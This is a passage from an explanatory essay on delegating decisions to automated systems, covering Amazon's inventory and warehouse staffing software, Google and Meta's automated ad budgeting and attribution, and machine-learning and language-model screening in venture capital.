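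The software's forecasts depended on consistent product data. At one point, forecasts were missing for some basic fashion products, including white socks, according to a second excerpt from Kantrowitz's book in TheWrap. Herbrich could not believe that socks were hard to predict and ordered a review of the data, which found 58,000 different color categories, many of them the result of misspellings and nonstandard names. Once Amazon standardized the colors, the forecasts returned to normal.

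This error was fairly easy to notice because anyone can see that a missing forecast is wrong. If the misspellings had instead made the forecast 30% too low, somebody would have needed an independent idea of how many white socks Amazon sells to notice. The head of machine learning also followed up the problem himself, and he could order a review of the inputs. A vendor manager with the same suspicion could have corrected her own sock order without fixing the cause.

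### What happened to the managers

Herbrich told Kantrowitz that vendor managers went "from typing to selecting." They stopped deciding how many units to buy and began looking for faulty inputs when the software made a mistake. Kantrowitz describes them as auditors. The job lost much of its prestige, which had come partly from contact with the world's top brands.

Many of them moved to other jobs inside the company as product or program managers, who develop new products and see them to completion. One former vendor manager, whom Kantrowitz calls Tim, knew of categories that had gone from 12 people to three in two years. At a meeting about the automation targets, Tim had asked whether the staff were working themselves out of a job. People laughed, but the presenter eventually agreed that human involvement would decrease.

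Amazon (2020) wrote that the program was meant to automate tasks so that employees could build new products, not to eliminate jobs. Jeff Wilke, former head of its consumer business, gave Kantrowitz the same explanation. The company's statement drew on an article by Kantrowitz, so it does not independently confirm his account.

Bloomberg reported that Amazon had a rare round of layoffs in 2018, that several senior executives left or were reassigned, and that the company merged its retail team with the team that ran the marketplace. Amazon replied that it was standardizing its tools and services for brands and resellers, had more than 16,000 corporate jobs open, and had created 130,000 jobs the year before.

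The retail team also declined because the marketplace was outperforming it. By 2015 the marketplace was selling more by value than the retail team, with far fewer employees. A person familiar with Amazon's finances told Bloomberg that the marketplace's operating margin was 10%, against 5% for retail. In annual sales meetings, a 15-person retail category team would see one person from the marketplace report faster growth. Amazon would probably have moved people out of retail even if its forecasts had stayed mediocre, so Hands off the Wheel alone does not explain the fall from 12 people to three.

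Amazon has since become more open about wanting fewer staff. Fortune (2026) reported that it laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in writing in June 2025 that the company would need fewer employees as AI made it more efficient. These figures cover the whole company and do not show what happened to its remaining buyers.

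### What was left of the veto

Managers' power to veto the software's orders was meaningful only if they had the information, time and standing to use it, and if their refusal changed the order. Former employees' accounts suggest that the last of these conditions held longest, because managers could still change what Amazon bought if they justified the change and, where necessary, got it approved.

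The vendor manager's independent information came largely from talking to brands, and Amazon automated some of those conversations. Around 2016 it stopped having vendor managers negotiate "lightning deals," short sales that move a lot of stock around holidays. Suppliers instead logged into a portal, which determined whether Amazon accepted the offer and how many units it would take. Suppliers using a portal have less occasion to mention a coming campaign, so managers lost a source of the knowledge that had justified their overrides, regardless of any rule about overriding.

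Software can be designed to make its orders easier to question. One version of Alibaba's system sets a target for total stock, and the order is the target minus what the company already has or expects to receive. A buyer may find it easier to judge whether 900 units is a sensible amount to hold than whether 340 is a sensible amount to order today. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) describes software developed at Amazon that likewise incorporates known features of good ordering policies, partly to make it easier to interpret.

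As Amazon's vendor managers took on more products, they had less time for each one. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that a vendor manager could handle a few hundred products twenty years earlier and that the number had since risen to between 10,000 and 100,000. An Amazon spokesperson said that Herbrich was using these numbers as an example and that people should not take them at face value. As an illustration, a manager who spends an entire 40-hour week reviewing products would have eight minutes for each of 300 products, about 14 seconds for each of 10,000, and less than a second and a half for each of 100,000. Managers with that many products can review only the exceptions that a person or system flags for them.

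Managers' standing suffered most directly, because senior executives had set targets for leaving the software alone. If a team must keep 95% of its actions hands-off, its managers can intervene in no more than 5%, whether the software is wrong 2% of the time or 10%. A low override rate would then show only that the team had met its target. Amazon does not appear to have published an override rate for the program.

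In the previous section's example, a firm stopped reviewing its AI system's recommendations because the reviews no longer paid for themselves. Amazon's executives went further and made it policy to discourage intervention. The forecasts were also improving, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each change reduced overrides. Executives chose the targets, category managers approved exceptions, and Herbrich's team could change the software and its data. Most of the discretion that vendor managers lost seems to have gone to these people rather than to the software. It is less clear whether they could judge the software's orders for millions of products any better than the vendor managers could.

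### Warehouse managers resist in 2026

A later dispute in Amazon's warehouses shows in more detail how the company treats overrides. Staffing a warehouse involves moving people between tasks, not choosing which products or projects get money. But accounts of the dispute draw on internal planning documents, while those of Hands off the Wheel rely mostly on interviews.

The software, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Business Insider obtained documents projecting that it could save nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

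By July 2026 Business Insider had also seen Slack messages about how managers were responding. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) and BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* report its findings second-hand. Managers overrode the staffing software, disabled it, found loopholes that let them add staff hours, and asked their superiors to switch off its controls. They complained that it recommended staff cuts in response to a brief slowdown in packages and pulled workers away from urgent areas. One manager asked whether it could distinguish a tall, heavy worker from a small 67-year-old when a job required strength and reach.

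Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations would not produce the expected savings if managers could ignore them. In one planning document quoted by Shopifreaks, "hard enforcement" was the end goal for 2026. Amazon also planned a target for fewer manual staffing interventions, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). Vendor managers had faced similar targets a decade earlier. Amazon said the story's premise was wrong. It said that it was piloting the tools at a small number of US sites to give managers better information, not to replace their judgment, and that the quotations came from an early-stage planning document.

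The planners had a reasonable case. A manager who keeps two spare workers may leave another area short, but she sees only the benefit to her own. Software cannot balance staffing across a building well if every area holds on to its people. However, managers remain accountable for the results, and they can see things on the warehouse floor that the software's data leave out. Vendor managers lost that kind of independent information when suppliers began dealing with a portal. This difference may help explain why warehouse managers have resisted more openly.

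Hard enforcement would also deprive Amazon of evidence about the software's faults. Each override records that an experienced manager thought the software was wrong, and the company can check what happened next. If many managers override the software just after a brief slowdown in packages, and their areas then do better than those that followed the recommendation, engineers know what to fix. Once managers can no longer refuse, Amazon will have to find such faults some other way.

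## Advertising budgets allocated by Google's and Meta's systems

Most of the discretion that Amazon's vendor managers lost seems to have gone to colleagues. A company that advertises through Google's Performance Max or Meta's Advantage+ gives similar discretion to a supplier. The company sets a budget and a goal, and the supplier's software decides which ads to buy. The supplier also sells the ads and reports how many sales they produced.

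### How the systems divide a budget

Advertisers used to run separate Google campaigns for search results, YouTube and other websites, each with its own budget. Performance Max, which Google opened to all advertisers in late 2021, can replace them with a single campaign. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the advertiser sets a budget, supplies material for the ads, and chooses which results to count, such as purchases or completed forms. Marketers call these results conversions. The advertiser can also set a target for either the cost per conversion or the return on ad spend, which is the revenue from each dollar of advertising.

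Whenever someone searches or opens a page with advertising space, Google runs an auction among advertisers. Performance Max estimates how likely the person is to convert, assembles an ad from the advertiser's text and images, and places a bid. Nobody at the advertiser approves the purchase. The split of the budget between, say, search and YouTube results from many such auctions. The advertiser can describe its likely customers, but Google uses the description as a hint and does not limit the ads to those people, as Rijo notes in *Explaining Performance Max* (2026), an article on the trade site PPC Land.

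Google's *Power More Conversions and Value through Cross-Channel Bid Optimization* explains that the bidding software seeks the best return on the next dollar, which can differ from the best average return. Suppose the first $100 of search ads brings 20 purchases and the next $100 only five, while the first $100 on YouTube brings eight. An advertiser with $200 gets 28 purchases by splitting the money and 25 by spending it all on search. A report would show YouTube at $12.50 per purchase and search at $5, yet moving YouTube's $100 to search would lose three purchases. Google therefore tells advertisers to judge a campaign by its overall results and not channel by channel. This advice is sound as long as the ads caused the purchases being counted.

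Meta's Advantage+ does much the same across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Threads and a network of outside apps. According to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), a sales campaign qualifies only if the advertiser lets Meta decide how to divide the budget among groups of ads, who sees them, and where they appear. Taking back any one of these decisions removes the whole campaign from Advantage+. The advertiser can still enter a preferred audience, but Meta treats it as a suggestion and strictly enforces only location and minimum age. One model narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand while a page loads, and another ranks the rest. No marketing manager could review choices at that speed, so the advertiser can control them only through the settings.

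### What advertisers can see and change

Performance Max started with few settings and little reporting. Google deliberately withheld results for individual channels, saying they could be "misleading," according to Search Engine Land's *Google says Performance Max ‘intentionally’ doesn’t show channel-specific KPIs*. The YouTube example supports Google's concern, but some advertisers suspected that Google also wanted to protect its push for automation.

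Buyers waited about three years for a way to block unwanted search terms in a single Performance Max campaign. Google had promised it in early 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Gains Negative Keywords, Insights, Reporting To PMax & Much More* (2024), and Akabas (2025) announced its release to all advertisers in *Kick off 2025 with new Performance Max features*. Buyers also complained about having to accept two networks outside Google's own sites: search boxes on partner websites, and the Google Display Network, which places ads on other companies' pages and apps. PPC Land reported in July 2026 that one agency president called both networks remnant supply and an associate director at another agency said buyers could not trust the product.

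Google has since given advertisers back a good deal of control. *About the channel performance report for Performance Max* describes a report that lists cost and conversions for each channel, with data from June 2025 onward. In 2026, Google began letting advertisers exclude lists of their existing customers and see results by age and gender, according to its *New Performance Max steering and reporting updates coming in 2026*.

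The largest change to budgets came on October 14, 2026. Advertisers can now give the two outside networks low priority and cap their share of the daily budget, according to Rijo (2026), in *Channel prioritization*. With a 5% cap on a $1,000 budget, Google aims to spend about $50 on those networks, and with a 0% cap it aims to spend nothing. Google calls the caps "best-effort" and warns that spending may occasionally exceed them.

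The percentage also applies to the budget rather than the money spent. Nordqvist (2026), in *Google Ads gives marketers a way to limit spending on secondary channels*, uses the example of a $200 daily budget with a 10% cap. If the campaign spends only $100 that day, the target for the capped channel is still $20, or a fifth of the day's spending.

These caps limit spending on other companies' websites and apps. Performance Max treats Search, YouTube, Maps, Gmail and Discover as a single block, so an advertiser that doubts the value of YouTube ads cannot rank them below search. Google was testing a slider for individual channels, including YouTube, in August 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Channel Settings Prioritization Slider (Alpha Test)* (2026).

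Meta has mostly moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 it stopped letting advertisers exclude people by detailed characteristics and said that campaigns performed 22% better without such exclusions. Its older shopping campaigns had a budget cap for existing customers, but the new structure does not. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* that brands will no longer be able to choose which apps show their ads.

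Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the newsletter Stratechery in May 2025 that the goal was for a business to state its objective and connect its bank account. The business would need no ad designs, no target audience and no measurement beyond reading "the results that we spit out." The Wall Street Journal reported a month later that Meta aimed to fully automate ad creation and targeting by the end of 2026.

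Meta announced an "end-to-end" set of AI advertising tools in June 2026. Advertisers would need to supply only context and guidance, according to *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026). Advertisers still choose the objective, the total budget and the country, and they can stop a campaign.

### Credited sales and caused sales

Google and Meta usually credit an ad with a sale if the buyer clicked on it or saw it within a set period beforehand. But the advertiser wants sales that would not have happened without the ad. Credited sales are a poor proxy for these wherever ads reach people who were about to buy anyway. For example, someone who types a shop's name into Google and clicks on its ad would often have clicked on the free link just below.

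Suppose a firm spends the same amount on two channels, A and B.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Credited sales | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per credited sale | $20 | $50 |
| Sales the ads caused | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost per caused sale | $200 | $100 |

Channel A costs less than half as much as channel B per credited sale, but twice as much per sale actually caused by the advertising. A system that optimizes for credited sales will move money toward A. If it shifts $50,000 from B to A and both channels keep performing at the same rates, the firm's reports will show credited sales rising 21%, from 7,000 to 8,500, while caused sales fall from 1,500 to 1,250. With a profit of $150 on each sale before advertising costs, the firm goes from earning $25,000 on its advertising to losing $12,500.

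Better bidding makes this problem worse, because a system that predicts purchases more accurately will also be better at finding people who would buy without seeing the ads. An advertiser can see every figure in the table's first three rows, but the last two require knowing what customers would have done without the ads, which click records don't show.

Searches for a company's own name are a real example of channel A. Google added controls for these searches to Performance Max in 2023, after retailers had spent millions bidding on their own trademarks, according to PPC Land's summary of a report in AdExchanger. Google's *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max* now explains how advertisers can exclude such searches, which they have to do themselves.

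Both companies say they try to account for whether an ad caused a conversion. Google says its attribution, the method that divides credit among ads, favors "the most incremental touchpoints," meaning the ads that made the most difference. In 2025 Meta introduced an option called incremental attribution, which aims for conversions that its models predict the ads will cause. These methods would narrow the gap between the conversions credited to ads and those the ads caused if their estimates were accurate, but an advertiser can't check that from the same company's dashboard. Experiments with real ads have shown that the errors can be large.

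### What advertising experiments found

The best-known evidence comes from eBay and predates both products. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes how eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine in 2012, while continuing on Google. Free search links immediately recovered 99.5% of the lost ad clicks, which showed that eBay had been paying for visitors who would have come anyway.

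It then tested ads on searches that did not mention its name, such as those for a type of guitar. For 60 days it stopped these ads in randomly chosen regions with about 30% of its US traffic, and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. It lost an estimated 63 cents of every dollar spent on the ads, though the margin of error was wide, from a loss of 3 cents to more than the whole dollar. A conventional analysis of spending and sales, even with adjustments for region and date, had estimated the return at more than 1,600%. The ads attracted new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, whose purchases barely changed.

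That last finding is relevant to the controls that Google has added and Meta has dropped. A firm with many loyal customers has good reason to limit what it spends on advertising to them. Without such a limit, a system that counts credited sales will tend to direct ads to these customers because they are the most likely to buy.

eBay was an unusually famous company, and its result does not hold for every advertiser. Coviello, Gneezy and Goette (2017) ran a similar experiment with the car-shopping site Edmunds.com and found that it lost more than half of the traffic from ads on its own name when it stopped buying them. Probably rivals' ads took some of those visitors. Two firms could thus enter the same goal into Performance Max, see similar reports, and get very different value from their money.

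Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook to test whether better data could replace experiments. In each, Facebook had randomly kept some users from seeing an ad, so the true effect was known fairly well. The researchers set the control group aside and tried to estimate the same effect by comparing users who saw the ad with similar users who did not. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, far more than an advertiser gets.

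Neither of their two methods came close to the experimental results. For outcomes late in the buying process, such as purchases, the median increase was 5% in the experiments, compared with 24% using the better method and 64% using the other. The errors were large because Facebook's software shows ads to people it expects to respond, and those people differ from others in ways that even this much data does not capture. The same problem affects any attribution model that relies only on observed behavior, although a company that regularly corrects its model with experiments could get more accurate estimates.

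The platforms also offer A/B tests, in which an advertiser compares two ads or two campaign settings. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, show that these tests can mislead, although they sound like the randomized trials used in medicine. The platform randomly assigns users to one ad or the other, but its software then chooses which users in each group see the ad, so the two ads may reach quite different people.

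Suppose ad Y works better than ad X on everyone. Frequent shoppers buy 12% of the time after seeing Y and 10% after seeing X, and occasional shoppers buy 2% and 1% of the time. If the software shows X to four frequent shoppers for every occasional one, and Y to four occasional shoppers for every frequent one, 8.2% of the people who see X will buy something, against 4% of those who see Y. The worse ad then appears about twice as effective in the test. According to Braun and Schwartz, an advertiser can still use such a test to find out which ad will get better results on that platform with that targeting, but not to learn why.

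There is less evidence on the automated products themselves, and much of it comes from the companies. When Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022, it cited 15 A/B tests in which the cost per purchase was 12% lower than in advertisers' usual campaigns. Advertising may have become cheaper, or the software may have shown ads to more people who would have bought anyway, and comparing purchases credited to the ads can't distinguish between these explanations.

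Newer tests mostly have the same limitation. In October 2026, Meta announced that it would turn on a product-browsing feature in ads that were already running, unless advertisers opted out. *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's evidence was a test of 117,700 advertisers, which showed 3% more conversions. PPC Land explains that Google lets advertisers test AI Max, a set of automated features for search campaigns, by switching it off for part of a campaign's traffic. This is useful for comparing settings, but both groups still see ads, so the test can't estimate what would happen without them.

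PPC Land also describes a program that the measurement firm Fospha ran with Google in late 2025, covering 25 online retail brands. Brands that put 10–20% of their Google budget into Demand Gen, another automated campaign type, recorded twice the return of brands that put in less than 5%. Unless the program assigned those shares at random, the more successful brands may have been more willing to try a new product. A convincing test would randomly withhold Performance Max or Advantage+ from some people or regions and count all of the firm's sales, including sales that the platform didn't attribute to an ad.

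### When the seller divides the budget and reports the results

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate does little harm to a superior whose aims he shares. Google and Meta share their advertisers' aims to a considerable extent, since an advertiser that makes money will usually spend more. But they earn the same from an ad whether or not it changed anyone's mind, and their product looks better when it is judged by the sales credited to ads than by the sales ads caused. They therefore have less reason than the advertiser to look for wasted spending.

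A change to Google's bidding shows how much can depend on a default. From August 17, 2026, campaigns that were short of budget and had been paying less than their cost target began to move back up toward it. In Google's example, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, a campaign with a target of $10 per conversion had been paying $5 and would now pay closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target. At $1,000 a day, that could mean about 100 conversions instead of 200. Google gave notice and explained how to avoid the increase, and an advertiser that enters $10 has said it will accept $10, but advertisers that did not act bore the higher cost.

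Google's *Optimization tips for channel performance* similarly suggests that advertisers who want their ads to appear on more channels raise their budgets if a campaign is meeting its targets, or relax the targets. Either change may well be sensible for a particular firm. But both allow Google to sell more advertising, whereas an independent adviser might sometimes recommend spending less.

Advertisers can remain responsible for ads they no longer control. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, from October 30, 2026, Meta's terms made advertisers solely responsible for changes its AI makes to their ads. Agencies complained that Advantage+ had added links, translations and AI-generated images they had never agreed to. A marketing manager who learns about an image after customers have seen it has had no chance to reject it.

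Defenders of these products can reply that automation saves money and that nobody has to use it. The argument about savings is strongest for small firms. A shop owner without a marketing department would otherwise have to guess at bids, and even an expert could not set a separate bid for each auction. Agencies with experts also choose to use the products. According to the head of search marketing at the agency PMG, several of its clients moved money into Performance Max after testing it against Google's ordinary shopping campaigns, and raised their spending on it by 10% on average.

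Advertisers can also run holdout tests, in which a random group of people or regions sees no ads, and compare total sales. Google announced in 2025 that its version of these tests could start at about $5,000. A firm with sales in many regions can run a test without relying on the platform's records or assessment. It can switch off its ads in some regions, as eBay did, and count the sales in its own accounts.

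A firm can use test results to correct the system's goal. Google lets advertisers assign different values to conversions by location, device or audience. If tests show that ads cause 60% of credited purchases by new customers and 10% of those by existing ones, a firm could value a $100 purchase at $60 for a new customer and $10 for an existing one. The software would then bid much less for existing customers. This gives the firm control, perhaps in a better way than overriding individual choices, but it requires someone to keep testing as customers and the software change.

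Small firms often gain the most from delegating, but they are often the least able to check the results because they can't learn much from such tests. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) examined 25 large experiments, most of which reached millions of people. The typical margin of error on the return was more than 100 percentage points wide because purchases vary so much from person to person. A firm that measured a return of 20% could not have ruled out a loss of 30% or a gain of 70%.

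Advertisers can at least stop a campaign immediately, without the cancellation costs that might deter a company from cancelling a bad stock order. The threat of leaving seems to have had some effect. PPC Land links Google's concessions to competition from ChatGPT, which began carrying ads in February 2026. PMG's head of search marketing said that added controls and reports had already led its clients to spend more on Performance Max. Competition gave Google a commercial reason to restore some human control in this case, although Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove it.

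However, few advertisers have left. Google's revenue from search advertising rose 17% in the second quarter of 2026, to $63.27 billion. Advertisers who switch may find similar automation elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI added an option to its advertising system that directs ads toward the clicks most likely to lead to a conversion.

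## How data-driven selection changes venture capital portfolios

Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, wait years to learn which investments succeeded, and they seldom find out how a company they rejected would have done with their money. They can't test their choices the way an advertiser can check reported sales by switching off ads in some regions. *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) cites a survey in which the average venture firm considered 200 companies and invested in four. Algorithms now do much of the rejecting, which can change what a fund owns even if people approve every investment.

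### Who chooses the companies

EQT Ventures, which has raised €2.6 billion across three funds, launched a platform called Motherbrain in 2016 to find and evaluate start-ups. Its head of AI, Alexander Fred-Ojala, described the current version in Tech.eu's *How EQT uses AI to see the startup world differently* (2025). Motherbrain collects public data on companies, such as website traffic, and ranks them by factors including traction and relevance to the fund. Dealmakers, the staff who look for investments, see the list and the reasons for each rank. They can also have AI agents assess a company by combining public data with EQT's own records. Language models search years of meeting notes, so a dealmaker can find out which colleague has met a founder and what they discussed.

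People still make the investments. EQT describes candidates as "identified with Motherbrain and assessed by EQT Ventures." EQT's *Anton Åström*, a profile of an engineer who helped build the platform, credits Motherbrain's agents and scoring models with shaping which companies the firm discovers and prioritizes. Dealmakers keep formal authority over every investment, but their real authority depends on how far down Motherbrain's ranking they look. EQT does not appear to have published how far they look, how often it backs companies that Motherbrain ranked low, or whether the companies Motherbrain found earned more than the others.

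*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30 interviews at firms that use AI heavily. One firm's system processes about 1,000 leads a week and forwards a few dozen. Another firm estimated that only the top 5–7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. At nearly all the firms, a committee of people makes the final decision, partly because the funds' outside investors expect partners to answer for that decision. Several firms had considered giving AI an indicative vote but found the systems too agreeable or too fragile to offer an independent opinion.

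Two unnamed funds went further. At one, the investment committee consists of two partners and an AI model, and it considers a deal only if the model's signal is positive, which gives the model a veto. The other fund has no committee, and its software triggers an investment when several models agree. This fund only joins financing rounds that other investors lead, on terms it sets in advance, and it uses the track record of a company's earlier investors as a proxy for the quality of the founders. It therefore still depends on the judgment of people at other funds.

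Public claims about AI-run funds are usually vaguer. Rebel Fund's *Sector Diversification Playbook for Early-Stage VC Funds*, for instance, advertises an algorithm that sorts start-ups from the accelerator Y Combinator into "Success," "Zombie" and "Dead." Outsiders can learn little from such labels about who approves an investment.

*DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) gives the best technical account of a system in use. Staff at Sapphire Capital Partners, the Belfast fund that uses the system, co-wrote the paper. A language model reads a start-up's pitch, checks it against web searches and the company register, and rates six categories from 0 to 100. Ordinary code then combines the ratings. If nothing outside the pitch supports a claim about, say, the market, the code caps that category at 78 for an early-stage company and 60 for a more mature one. A second call to the model looks for contradictions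 and can lower a rating by up to 20 points, but cannot raise it.

DealsFlow can automatically reject an application that scores below a threshold the fund sets, but it cannot approve one. Anyone who overrides its recommendation has to justify this in writing. These rules protect the fund from founders' exaggerations and from unapproved spending. But every safeguard in the scoring lowers ratings, and nobody has to sign off on a rejection. In a test on 20 applications, analysts' time per application fell from 45 minutes to 19, but 70% of the reports needed at least one correction. If a mistake leads to the rejection of a good application, it will go uncorrected unless somebody reads the report anyway.

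### Why a survival score can pick the wrong companies

Wrongly rejecting a company matters so much in venture capital because a few investments earn most of the money. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) estimates that the top 5% of US venture capitalists made the investments behind about 90% of the industry's net profits. It also cites one fund in which about 8% of investments brought in about 55% of gross returns.

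Suppose a fund can buy two types of company at $1 million each. Type A has a 40% chance of returning twice the money, and type B has a 5% chance of returning fifty times the money. Both return nothing otherwise.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40% | 5% |
| Return if successful | 2 times | 50 times |
| Expected return | 0.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Expected successes among 20 companies | 8 | 1 |
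| Chance that all 20 fail | Under 0.01% | 36% |

A score that predicts survival will rank every type A company above every type B company. A fund that follows the score can expect to turn $20 million into $16 million, while a fund that buys only type B companies can expect to turn it into $50 million. For the first several years, though, the fund that follows the score will look better managed, because it will have eight surviving companies and the other fund will have one.

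The fund's managers may also have their own reasons to prefer type A. If companies succeed or fail independently, a fund with 20 type B companies has more than a one-in-three chance of losing everything, which would probably end its managers' careers. With 60 companies, the risk falls to about 5%. A large fund, or an outside investor who spreads money over many funds, can therefore give much less weight to survival than the partners of a small fund can.

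This is hard to fix by training the score on expected returns, because successes are rare and leave few examples to learn from. Type B breaks even at a 2% chance of success. Among 100 past companies of that type, a 5% chance would produce five successes on average and a 2% chance would produce two, which is too small a difference to tell the two rates apart reliably. Survival and later funding rounds are much more common, so a model can learn to predict them from the data a fund has.

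### What studies of older models found

Diag Davenport's *Predictably Bad Investments* (2022) supports using algorithms to avoid bad investments. Davenport collected data on 16,054 start-ups that had been through leading accelerators and incubators. LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* reports that Davenport trained a model on start-ups from 2009–2013 and tested it on those from 2014–2016, using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. About half of the investments were predictably bad, meaning that investors could have expected a better return elsewhere. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), these investments cost investors over $900 million, and putting that money into an S&P 500 index fund would have raised the cumulative return by 10%. However, the data came from PitchBook, a commercial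 database that shows companies as they are now, so the model may have used facts that investors did not have at the time.

Lyonnet and Stern avoided this problem with official French surveys of 121,936 new companies, which recorded over 100 facts about each company and its founder at the start. They trained a similar model on companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006 to predict revenue at age five, and tested it on those founded in 2010. Venture investors had backed 120 of the test companies. The 120 companies that the model ranked highest failed less often than the venture-backed ones and included more top performers.

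Lyonnet and Stern estimate that investors would have raised their average return multiple by 40% if they had dropped the half of their companies with the lowest predictions, and by 50% if they had chosen the companies with the highest predictions in the same industries and places. The researchers couldn't observe returns, so they estimated them from revenue and typical deal terms. They also couldn't tell which companies wanted venture capital, though the model's choices still did better among founders who reported trouble raising money and plans to grow.

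Lyonnet and Stern's main model predicts the logarithm of revenue, so its predictions partly reflect whether a company will survive. A failed company counts as 0, one with €400,000 in revenue as about 6, and one with €4 million as about 8.3. Avoiding failure therefore adds more than twice as much as growing tenfold. To check for this, they also trained models to predict which companies would be in the top 5% by revenue, and the companies these models chose again had higher revenue than the venture-backed ones. A model trained to predict exits (sales of companies or stock exchange listings) found only as many exits as the human investors had.

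*Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2022) examines how venture capital portfolios change when funds adopt data technology. It compares the text of each start-up's business description with those of earlier venture-backed companies in its industry. Funds that adopted the technology shifted toward start-ups that resembled earlier ones, and became better at avoiding failures among these. They also became less likely to back breakthrough companies, which HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* defines as start-ups that go public or obtain highly cited patents.

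Funds that already wanted safer companies might have been the first to buy the software. To separate this preference from the software's effect, Bonelli used the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made it cheaper to start software and web businesses. Funds that invested in those fields suddenly had more start-ups to screen, and so more reason to automate. This makes it more plausible that the technology caused the shift, but cheaper computing may also have changed the kinds of start-ups seeking funding. The study covers machine learning from before large language models became widespread, and nobody seems to have repeated it for funds that use them.

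Data tools can also help funds find companies outside investors' usual networks. ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists* reports that companies found this way do especially well when they succeed. After a fund using these tools first invested in a region with little venture activity, activity there rose by roughly 10–30%. This is compatible with Bonelli's finding, because the companies a fund discovers in new regions can still be familiar kinds of businesses. The software may therefore help founders far from the usual centers even if it does not help those with unusual ideas.

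### Tests of language models

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) gave nine language models the anonymized education and career records of 9,000 founders. About 9% of the founders had succeeded, meaning their company was sold or listed for more than $500 million, or raised more than that. When DeepSeek-V3 predicted success, it was right 59% of the time, but it found only 3% of the successful founders. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 69% of them, but only by selecting about half of all the founders.

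The benchmark ranks models by a score that combines precision (the share of picks that succeed) and recall (the share of successes found), giving precision twice the weight. Chen and colleagues justify this by arguing that a bad investment costs more than a missed one. Lyonnet and Stern quote the opposite view from a book on venture investing: "home runs matter; strikeouts don't." If that view is right, the benchmark favors cautious models even though venture investing depends on finding exceptional companies.

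GPT-4o came first in this ranking, with a precision of 29%. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 5.6% that Chen and colleagues give for top venture firms, because successful founders are much rarer in reality (about 1.9%) than in the benchmark. If GPT-4o correctly identified the same share of successes and failures in the real market, its precision would fall to about 7%. It would also be working only from founders' records, without any information about the product.

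A simple rule does almost as well as the best models on this kind of data. In *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026), a rule that checks whether a founder has already had a successful exit scored 0.29 on the same combined measure. A language model that read the profiles without training examples scored 0.13, and a statistical model with 28 features scored 0.30. Adding features extracted by a language model made no measurable difference. The models may therefore be learning mostly that successful founders tend to succeed again, which does not help identify founders who will succeed for the first time.

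Language models can make the scoring of founders easier to question by writing explicit rules that a partner can read and object to. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote such rules for predicting success, and 37.5% of the founders selected with them succeeded. But the method discards any rule that applies to fewer than 1% of founders, so it leaves out the rarest patterns.

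Results on real investment decisions are weaker. In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models argue for and against a start-up, and tested it on 259 start-ups from five funds' watchlists. They report that it matched the investors' precision, but the investors had backed only six of the companies, two of which succeeded. On the half of the start-ups reserved for the final test, the system scored 0.24 on a standard measure of ranking quality. A random ranking would have scored about 0.25, because a quarter of the start-ups succeeded.

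Tang and Carson tested DealsFlow on 142 of the fund's investments that were at least three years old. Given one company that the fund had written off and one that it had not, DealsFlow rated the written-off company lower 71% of the time. A language model without the caps and the second check did so 68% of the time. Both figures may be too high, because the searches returned present-day web pages and successful companies leave more evidence. Outside sources supported 64% of the factual categories for companies that later more than doubled in value, compared with 38% for write-offs.

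Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ruled out hindsight by having language models rank 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, and combining their judgments with the models' did not improve on the best model alone. This is strong evidence that a language model can predict how much the public will pledge within weeks, but the study did not test whether one can predict which companies will be worth fifty times as much in ten years.

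Better models have since replaced all those used in these tests. Newer models may well assess pitches more accurately, but a fund will still have only a few past successes on record.

### The companies a fund turns down

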